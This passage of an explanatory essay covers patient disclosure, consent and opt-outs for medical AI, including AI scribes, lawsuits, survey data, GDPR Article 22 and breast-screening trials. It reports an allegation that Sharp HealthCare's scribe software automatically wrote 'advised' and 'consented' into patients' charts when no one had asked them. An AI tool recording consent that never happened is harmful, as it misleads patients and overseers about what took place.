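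| French bioethics law (August 2021) | Professionals who use a medical device that learned from large amounts of data | Sets no particular time, but the patient must also hear about any resulting interpretation | Covers medical devices only |

The California law requires the notice at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

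None of this would help Ruth in California, because a sepsis score on her doctor's screen isn't a message to her. In Texas, SB 1188 would probably require a doctor who used the alert to decide about antibiotics to tell her so, even if the doctor had checked its advice. The other Texas act is harder to apply to her case, because it takes the content of its notice from a rule for government agencies. That rule requires agencies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, and Ruth never interacts with the score. In France, the answer would depend on whether the score was a medical device.

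California's exception treats a message as the clinician's own once she has reviewed it. That makes sense if she reads it carefully, but clinicians in the experiments with planted errors often missed mistakes in AI advice. The patient cannot tell how carefully the clinician reviewed the message. Texas's SB 1188, by contrast, requires practitioners to review AI-generated records and also tell patients about the AI.

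All four laws are about informing patients. None requires patients' consent, so they fall short of the World Health Organization's guidance, which calls for it.

### Asking before the recording starts

An AI scribe, also called ambient documentation, records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the medical record. It isn't decision support unless it also suggests a diagnosis or treatment. But it shows how hospitals handle consent in practice, because many ask patients for consent at each visit.

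Privacy law is one reason doctors ask patients for consent before using an AI scribe. In California, recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for Californian physicians, advises them to explain the tool in plain language at the start of the visit and get verbal consent from everyone in the room, including relatives. Patients should be able to decline without penalty, and the recording should stop immediately if they change their minds. The doctor then documents the answer, and the guide suggests the wording "AI scribe explained; patient verbally consented/declined".

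Practice elsewhere can be looser. The *Ambient Research Summary* (2025) from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, concludes that providers there don't have to obtain consent but may be wise to tell patients. Some providers post a notice in the waiting room or exam room.

A sign on the wall is easier to miss than a question, and missing it may matter more in some appointments than in others. Kaiser Permanente's AI scribe, announced in 2024, is also for mental health providers, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). A patient may not mind being recorded during a visit about a sore knee but could feel differently in therapy.

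### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

A consent process must also produce a credible record. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes a suit that Jose Saucedo filed in state court in late November 2025 against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group. Sharp had started using Abridge, an AI scribe, that April. Saucedo says he found out that it had recorded his July appointment only when he read his notes.

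According to the complaint, the software automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when this had not happened. Saucedo says that when he contacted the clinic, it apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him the file could stay on the company's servers for about a month.

The lawsuit is a proposed class action on behalf of patients Sharp may have recorded, estimated in the suit at more than 100,000. ArcaMax reports that the suit cites a state law allowing damages of $5,000 per violation. At one violation per patient, damages would exceed $500 million. Sharp has declined to comment on the allegations, beyond saying that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities. No ruling or settlement appears to have been publicly reported.

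If the central allegation is true, the problem is that software inserted the same kind of consent statement that the Californian guide recommends. The statement is useful evidence when a doctor types it after asking the patient, but if software adds it to every note, the notes record consent whether or not anyone asked. Similarly, a log can record that a clinician accepted an alert even if she never read it.

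The recording might settle such a dispute if it began early enough, but patients may not be able to get it. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge ruled that patients have no right to these recordings because the audio serves administrative purposes and is similar to handwritten notes. A hospital that deletes recordings quickly protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of whether they agreed.

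Other patients have since brought similar cases. In April 2026, patients sued two more Californian organisations, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court over their use of Abridge, TechTarget reports. Two lawsuits from November 2026 put more weight on what happens to the recordings:

- Ferrarin (2026), in *Highmark Health Network Hit With Suit Over AI Recording Use*, reports a case in Pennsylvania against Allegheny Health Network and its parent company. The complaint accepts that patients knew about the tool, according to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, but alleges that nobody told them their conversations would go to Abridge, which could keep them for commercial purposes.
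- A mother in Ohio alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital recorded her children's visits without meaningful notice, and that the supplier used the data to improve its AI. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describes the complaint.

These allegations are also unproven, but a ruling about a different product suggests that reuse of the data could matter in court. In August 2026 a federal judge in California let much of a case go ahead against Otter.ai, which makes software that transcribes online meetings. Otter argued that it was only the meeting host's recording tool. The court disagreed because Otter allegedly kept the conversations and used them to train its own models, according to National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER*. If other courts apply that reasoning to hospitals, telling patients "we use AI to take notes" may not be enough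 when the supplier also wants to train its models on the recordings.

### What patients want to know

Patients may be less willing to consent to an AI tool when they hear more about it. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) studied a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York and surveyed 103 patients who had already experienced an AI scribe. After a brief explanation of the tool, 84 patients (81.6 percent) consented, compared with 57 (55.3 percent) after a longer one that covered its AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

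The survey included hypothetical scenarios, so patients may choose differently in front of their doctor. Lawrence and colleagues make no claim about cause. The sample was also young and highly educated, with an average age of 37 and more than 80 percent college graduates. Still, a fall of 26 percentage points is large enough to suggest that some patients who agree after a short explanation would not agree after a full one.

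Most of the patients' questions were about data. Nearly all of them rated these as important or very important to their decision:

- who had access to the recordings (98.1 percent)
- how the clinic used the audio (96.1 percent)
- where the audio went (96.1 percent).

In addition, 77.7 percent wanted to know whether it was legally risky to discuss illegal activity in a recorded visit, and 59.2 percent didn't want the supplier to have their data. About a third said they were more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, and about half when discussing illicit activity. If patients leave things out, their doctor could give them worse care even when the transcript is accurate.

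While 63.1 percent of patients were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, only 42.7 percent were comfortable with it supporting treatment plans and 30.1 percent with it supporting diagnosis. Informed consent law seems to require the least disclosure for the uses that these patients liked least. The survey results don't prove that AI advice is legally material, since the test concerns a reasonable patient and not a majority in a survey. Cohen also warns that such opinions depend on how common AI is and how much people have heard about it, which depends partly on whether doctors have to disclose it.

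Not everyone wants to be told. In a small survey reported in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, 28 of 54 people wanted to be told about AI note-taking, 13 didn't mind and 13 didn't want to be told. Asked how often a clinic should seek consent, 24 chose every time it used the AI, 12 chose every visit and six chose once for all future visits. The other 12 preferred the clinic not to use AI at all.

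How a hospital asks probably also affects whether patients agree. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report on more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused after standard notification such as a sign or a verbal explanation. In the New York survey, almost 45 percent did not consent after the longer explanation. The settings are too different to compare directly. A very low refusal rate could mean that patients are content, that they haven't understood what happens to the recording, or that they don't feel able to object.

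Clinicians in New York recognised that patients might find it hard to refuse. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one physician asked. Another thought explaining the AI was a waste of time when every second of the visit counts. Some suggested asking for consent at check-in, though others thought it more honest to ask just before recording.

Lawrence and colleagues recommend giving patients details before the visit and asking for a short confirmation in the room. They would keep this separate from the general consent form and, in some cases, let patients agree to recording for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. Sending details ahead would give patients time to think, but only if they read them. Physicians Practice (2026) warns that people with low literacy may be more likely to decline an AI scribe. They could also find a written explanation hardest to use.

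## Can a patient refuse AI, and what happens then?

Suppose a nurse tells Ruth at admission that software will check her record for signs of sepsis, and Ruth answers that she doesn't want AI involved in her care. She might mean that a company shouldn't train its next model on her blood results, or that a computer shouldn't order her antibiotics. The hospital could respect either wish and still use the software to score her sepsis risk all night and show her doctor every score.

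### Four things a patient might refuse

| What the patient refuses | What the record system must do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data to train a model | Leave her out of every data extract for developers, and list the earlier extracts that include her | Give an invented patient this refusal, run each extract and search for her |
| Running the model on her | Check for a refusal each time, before any of her data reach the model | Change the invented patient's results and confirm that the model receives nothing |
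| Showing the output to her clinicians | Hide the score, and anything that reveals it, from everyone treating her | Log in as a nurse, a doctor and a pharmacist, and check screens, messages and worklists |
| Acting on the output without human review | Hold any order the software creates until a clinician confirms it | Leave an order unanswered and confirm that nothing happens |

If a patient refuses to have an AI model run on their data, there is no output to show or act on. A developer could still use the patient's record for training unless the patient refuses that too. Refusing training works best early, because deleting data from a dataset doesn't remove what an existing model has learned from it. A late refusal usually protects the patient only from future models.

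Hiding the output is the most awkward of the four. If software moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list, the radiologist can infer the result even when the label is hidden. The hospital would also hold a warning that Ruth's doctor couldn't see, which would be hard to defend if she then died of sepsis. Silent trials put patients in this position, but only while the hospital doesn't know whether the warnings are any good. Once the hospital relies on the tool, not running the model seems the better way to honour an objection to its advice.

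If the model hasn't run, the screen should state that the patient is not being scored. Otherwise, a doctor who is used to alerts could take their absence as a sign of low risk.

Each test also needs a second invented patient with the same results but no refusal. If the model scores neither patient, the cause may be a broken connection rather than a working opt-out. Tests with invented patients reveal only the faults somebody thought to look for, so the hospital should also account for its real patients.

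The GEMINI study, which tried AI as an extra check on breast screening in north-east Scotland, shows why. De Vries (2025), in *Reporting Summary*, gives the figures for everyone who attended:

| What happened | Women |
|---|---|
| Opted out | 93 |
| Left out because of a technical recall | 175 |
| Images never reached the AI because of an IT fault | 4,992 |
| Images met the AI's exclusion criteria | 1,260 |
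| AI read the images | 10,901 |
| Total | 17,421 |

An old coding error ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, which kept the images from reaching the AI. More than 50 times as many women missed the AI reading because of this fault as because they refused it. The fault did them little harm, since human readers examined their mammograms as usual. The opposite fault, sending the AI the images of women who had refused it, might go unnoticed because their care would look normal. Checking a daily count like the one in the table against the list of refusals could catch both kinds of fault.

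### Why should patients be able to refuse?

In 2020 Ploug and Holm, the philosophers whom Hatherley criticises, gave three grounds for a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they explain that this right entitles patients to have physicians make the diagnosis or plan the treatment, but not to avoid all equipment that contains AI.

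One ground for refusing AI is the physician's role in helping patients form preferences and act on them. A man with prostate cancer may not know how much he minds the risk of incontinence until he talks it through with someone. Holm adds, in the lecture slides *AI in medicine*, that AI advice mostly assumes a fixed ranking of patients' interests. If doctors offer only the options that suit that ranking, the patient may not hear about the one he would have chosen.

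Another ground for refusal is that AI systems can be biased and hard to understand. This ground is weaker when the tool is well tested, and doctors can be biased too. It is stronger for patients from groups that barely appear in the training data.

The remaining ground for refusal is concern about AI's effects on society. A patient might think the software is accurate but worry that hospitals will stop training people to read scans. Ploug and Holm regard refusal on this ground as a political right. It lets her act on such concerns as a citizen, provided they meet standards of rationality and public reason (roughly, reasons that people with different worldviews could accept).

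The legal scholar Iñigo de Miguel Beriain supports the right but rejects this last justification, because if only rational concerns count, somebody has to judge each patient's ideology or religion. He bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead, so a patient wouldn't have to defend her reasons. Hospitals already treat some refusals this way. For example, a Jehovah's Witness can decline a blood transfusion without convincing the surgeon that the belief is reasonable.

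His version is easier to apply at a reception desk, but it doesn't answer Hatherley's complaint that such a right is too broad. If anything, it widens the right, which makes its limits more important. De Miguel Beriain proposes at least three limits: a refusal shouldn't oblige a physician to cause needless harm or give futile treatment, it shouldn't cost too much to honour, and it shouldn't deprive other patients of adequate care.

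The grounds for refusing AI also support different kinds of refusal. A patient who wants help working out her preferences mainly needs a doctor who talks to her, and the doctor can do that with a risk score on the screen. A patient who distrusts a biased model has reason to refuse its use in her care. Only the social concern clearly supports refusing to let her data train AI, since a patient who fears the spread of AI has little reason to help improve it.

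### What a refusal costs

The simplest objection is that patients who refuse AI may get worse or slower care. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* that a clinician without a language model may compile a patient's information more slowly and less completely. They also worry that care without AI could become second-class if AI becomes the norm.

How much a patient loses by opting out depends on the tool. The 11 extra cancers and 44 unnecessary recalls in GEMINI were among the 10,901 women whose images the AI read. A woman who opted out therefore gave up roughly a one in 1,000 chance of having a cancer found that the usual reading had missed, and avoided a four in 1,000 chance of an unnecessary recall. University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports the same gain as a 10.4 percent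 increase in detection. Both figures are accurate, but a woman deciding whether to opt out would probably find the one in 1,000 figure more useful.

In the Nairobi clinics, patients whose clinicians had no AI did about as well over two weeks as those whose clinicians had it, so refusing it there might have done very little harm. Patients would lose far more by refusing a system that diagnosed complex cases much better than the available doctors. Temsah and colleagues also accept that refusing can be a rational response to uncertainty, especially for people from groups barely included in a model's testing.

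A refusal can also disadvantage other patients. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement in the implementation of artificial intelligence* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops where 31 developers, clinicians, patient representatives and other specialists discussed software that analyses cells a patient collects by swallowing a sponge on a string. One participant said "The NHS is not designed for choice" and suggested that focusing on choice could be unethical when the service has more pressing problems. Patients don't currently choose how a laboratory processes their samples. Other participants thought it could be unethical to leave people who distrust AI with no alternative.

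The extra work for staff depends heavily on how many people refuse. Suppose a screening programme for 100,000 women replaces its second human reader with AI, which saves 100,000 human readings before any arbitration. If 0.5 percent of women refuse, staff still have to do 500 of those readings. If 20 percent refuse, they have to do 20,000. A few refusals add little work while staff still do the same task for everyone else. If AI takes over the whole task, even a few refusals become expensive, because the hospital must keep someone trained and available for a handful of patients. That person will also get little practice.

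The last objection is that patients have no right to dictate which tools a clinician uses. In *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, an interview study about stroke care, one patient pointed out that nobody asks patients whether a doctor may use a computer or which literature she may read. This resembles Cohen's argument about disclosure. It is persuasive for a tool that only helps the doctor think, but less so when the tool sends the patient's history to an outside company or places an order that no doctor has checked.

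Temsah and colleagues distinguish between asking a hospital to stop doing something and asking it to provide something. They give considerable weight to a patient's request that a language model not process her records. But they don't think a hospital always has to meet a request for a complete parallel service without AI, which would require staff and money.

The distinction helps, although one request often involves the other. If Ruth's hospital stops scoring her, somebody has to watch for sepsis in another way. Under the steps Temsah and colleagues suggest, the nurse would first ask Ruth what worries her. If she is worried about a company keeping her data, the hospital may be able to exclude it from training and keep the alerts. If she objects to the score itself, the nurse would explain that staff will rely on their usual observations and might recognise an infection later than they would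 with the score. The nurse would then record what Ruth refused, her reasons, and anything the hospital can't switch off.

*The ménage à trois of healthcare* proposes letting patients accept or reject AI at each step of their care, with the consequences explained each time. That could work for a planned operation, but on a ward that runs dozens of models, the repeated explanations and decisions would exhaust patients and staff.

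### A second opinion instead

Ploug and Holm later argued that a right to a second opinion, meaning an independent assessment of the diagnosis or treatment plan, protects patients better than a right to refuse AI. A patient who refuses AI may avoid its mistakes, but she doesn't correct them, and she loses any benefit it offers. As AI improves, people will also be tempted to give up the right to refuse. A patient who asks for a second opinion can keep the AI's advice and still have someone check it.

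They think this right matters especially for AI, partly because AI repeats its errors. An unchanged model will generally give the same answer to the same data, so asking it again achieves nothing, whereas a doctor can reconsider. Automation bias is another reason, because a physician who has come to rely on the software may no longer check it independently.

They also accept that the second opinion could come from another AI system. This would be cheaper than a doctor's opinion, and they expect doctors' independent judgement to become harder to find as automation bias and loss of skill spread. The second system would have to be substantially independent of the first, but they don't specify what that requires.

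For example, two systems might each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients and give the wrong answer for 100 of them.

| | Unrelated errors | Half of each system's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| They disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 98.8% | 94.4% |

Agreement between the two systems is very reassuring if their errors are unrelated. But if they share errors, the second system repeats half of the first one's mistakes, and those patients leave more confident in a wrong diagnosis. When the systems disagree, each is right half the time in this example, so the patient learns that there is doubt but not which one is right. The disagreement still has to be settled, probably by a doctor or a further test.

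Time is a further difficulty. Patients now get second opinions mostly for treatment that can wait, but automation bias is more likely when doctors are in a hurry. Ploug and Holm recognise that urgent care would need a different arrangement. An automatic check by another system might be fast enough for Ruth's alert, but it would be a safety feature of the hospital's software more than a right she exercises.

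A 2025 commentary by Ploug, Holm and three co-authors calls for patients to have rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*. Ploug and Holm also argue that patients should be able to choose a fully automated decision if it is likely to lead to a better outcome than one with human participation.

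### What the law offers

European law contains no specific right to refuse medical AI. The nearest thing is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The word "solely" excludes most decision support. If Ruth's doctor reads the alert, examines her and prescribes antibiotics, the doctor has made the decision. Article 22 also allows a hospital to make a fully automated decision using health data if the patient explicitly consents, or if a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest and protects the patient's rights.

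A court ruling from December 2023 made the boundary less clear. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. The agency argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

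The ruling suggests that in medicine, a doctor's presence may not be enough. If staff gave antibiotics whenever the sepsis alert appeared, a patient could argue that the score was the real decision. By contrast, the clinical officers in the Nairobi trial disregarded so much of the tool's advice that they do not seem to have drawn strongly on it. A hospital's log of overrides could therefore become legal evidence. But the ruling concerned credit, and it does not set a threshold for how often a doctor must disagree.

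Article 22 may matter more for patients whom software clears than for those it flags. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024) describes diagnostic systems that show a health professional the original image only in borderline cases. Nobody looks at the images that the software classifies as negative with high confidence. A patient sent home on that basis has a much stronger argument than Ruth that the decision was solely automated.

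Even then, the hospital could meet her objection by having a person review the case. Article 22 covers only one of the four things a patient might refuse, action on the output without human review. It doesn't stop a hospital from running the model or showing the result to a doctor. Van Kolfschooten also considers the right to physical integrity, which lets patients refuse a procedure such as surgery by an autonomous robot. She finds that this right doesn't guarantee them human intervention or treatment without AI.

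The EU's AI Act adds little to a patient's ability to refuse AI. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but van Kolfschooten notes that this right excludes AI medical devices. It might still cover a system for triaging emergency patients, because the Act lists that use separately. An explanation also comes after the decision, so it can help a patient complain but not refuse. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* criticises the Act more broadly for creating duties for companies more than rights for the people their systems affect. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, fits that description, since it lets the person overseeing the system, not the patient, reject an output.

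The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. The Act allows more such decisions than before, as long as people can get information about them, comment on them, contest them and ask for human intervention. But significant decisions that use health data still need the patient's explicit consent, or a basis in law or contract together with a substantial public interest.

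A doctor who clicks "accept" without reading may not meet the test of meaningful involvement, which seems right. Genuine decision support remains outside the restriction. Data-protection specialists at the 2023 workshops had raised a more basic question about the old rules, whether an AI tool's report counts as a "decision" at all. The new Act defines a "significant" decision but doesn't specify whether a medical report counts as a decision.

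### Opting out of AI in breast screening

The clearest example of a working opt-out comes from research. EDITH is a UK trial that plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 breast screening centres. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), its registry entry, gave May 2026 as the planned start of enrolment. The trial randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three methods:

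- Two people read the mammograms, as they do now.
- One person reads them, and AI then looks for cancers that person may have missed.
- AI first rates the likelihood of cancer, and one person reads the images if it is low or two if it is high.

Women get a link to the study information with their screening invitation. According to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), a woman who doesn't want AI can phone or email the centre, say so when she books, or tell staff at the appointment. Two NHS experts will then read her images without AI, and the researchers won't use her data in the results.

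If a woman changes her mind after the appointment, AI may already have read her mammogram, and the centre can't undo that. The researchers can delete her data, but only until they have analysed them and published the results. A centre could act on more late refusals by waiting a day or two before sending images to the AI, but everyone would get their results later.

This opt-out is more generous than Article 22, which wouldn't apply because people still read every mammogram. It is relatively easy to provide, since two human readers are the current standard and one of the three groups gets them anyway. If the NHS adopts AI permanently and reduces its reading staff, the opt-out will be harder to provide.

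The National Data Opt-out lets NHS patients in England stop the use of their confidential records for research and planning, but it doesn't affect their own care. A woman who has registered with it will still be randomised in EDITH, and AI may still read her mammogram, but the researchers won't collect her data for the results. To avoid the AI, she also has to tell the screening centre. Some people who signed up to the national scheme will probably assume that they have already opted out of AI.

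In GEMINI, 93 of 17,421 women (0.5 percent) opted out. The share who objected to AI could be higher, because a woman can opt out only if she knows about the AI, objects to it and tells someone. For example, if only one in 20 had noticed the information, the 93 women would be about 10 percent of those who knew. As with AI note-taking, how staff tell people probably matters a good deal.

Researchers also have a reason to like low opt-out rates. De Vries notes that the opt-out design, and the small number of women who opted out, limited the risk that the study's participants were unusual. Researchers running such studies therefore gain little from making the opt-out more prominent.

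In EDITH, researchers will measure how many women opt out and ask them why. They also plan to interview a small number of women. To find out whether the women who didn't opt out accepted AI or just hadn't heard about it, the researchers could ask a random sample of women after their appointments whether they knew that AI might read their images.

### Who can't refuse

Some patients can't decide about AI when they need treatment. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, points to life-threatening emergencies, in which explaining the options could delay treatment, and to people who are unconscious or delirious. Children may depend on parents whose views on AI differ from theirs. In *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, a focus-group study, one participant considered how she would decide for someone who would have refused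 AI. She would respect the refusal if AI only made things faster, but would feel "kind of forced to" accept AI if nothing else could do the job.

A hospital could record refusals in advance, as it does for some treatments, so that staff can find them in an emergency. It has to choose a default for everyone else. If software helps a stroke team treat people sooner, using it on a patient who can't speak seems reasonable. Using that patient's scan for training can wait until he recovers and someone can ask him.

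Patients may not know that software is scoring them in the background. Most of the veterans in the VA's monthly suicide risk scoring, for example, will never hear from anyone about it. Leaving one veteran out should be technically simple, and his ordinary care would continue as before, but he can't ask to be left out if he doesn't know that the score exists. AI can also be hidden in equipment. Holm warns that AI built into medical devices may in practice remove the option of a diagnosis without it.

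Some places have nobody to take over from the software. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read chest X-rays at sites without trained readers. They argue that patients there aren't told that AI analysed their X-ray and have no formal way to request a human check. They base this on published studies and policy documents rather than patient interviews, so some clinics may do better. They add that some people in Ghana describe their symptoms to a chatbot on their phone and may have no other convenient source of advice.

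A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, wrote that refusal is "not really a right that can be enacted" without an equally available alternative. The World Health Organization advises that patients who withhold consent should keep their access to essential services, but a clinic without a radiologist can't offer a human reading of an X-ray. It may be able to offer a different test. A patient being checked for tuberculosis who doesn't want software to read his X-ray, for example, could go straight to a laboratory test of his sputum, if the clinic can afford one. A Ghanaian who stops using the chatbot has to find a doctor, and he was using it largely because doctors are scarce.
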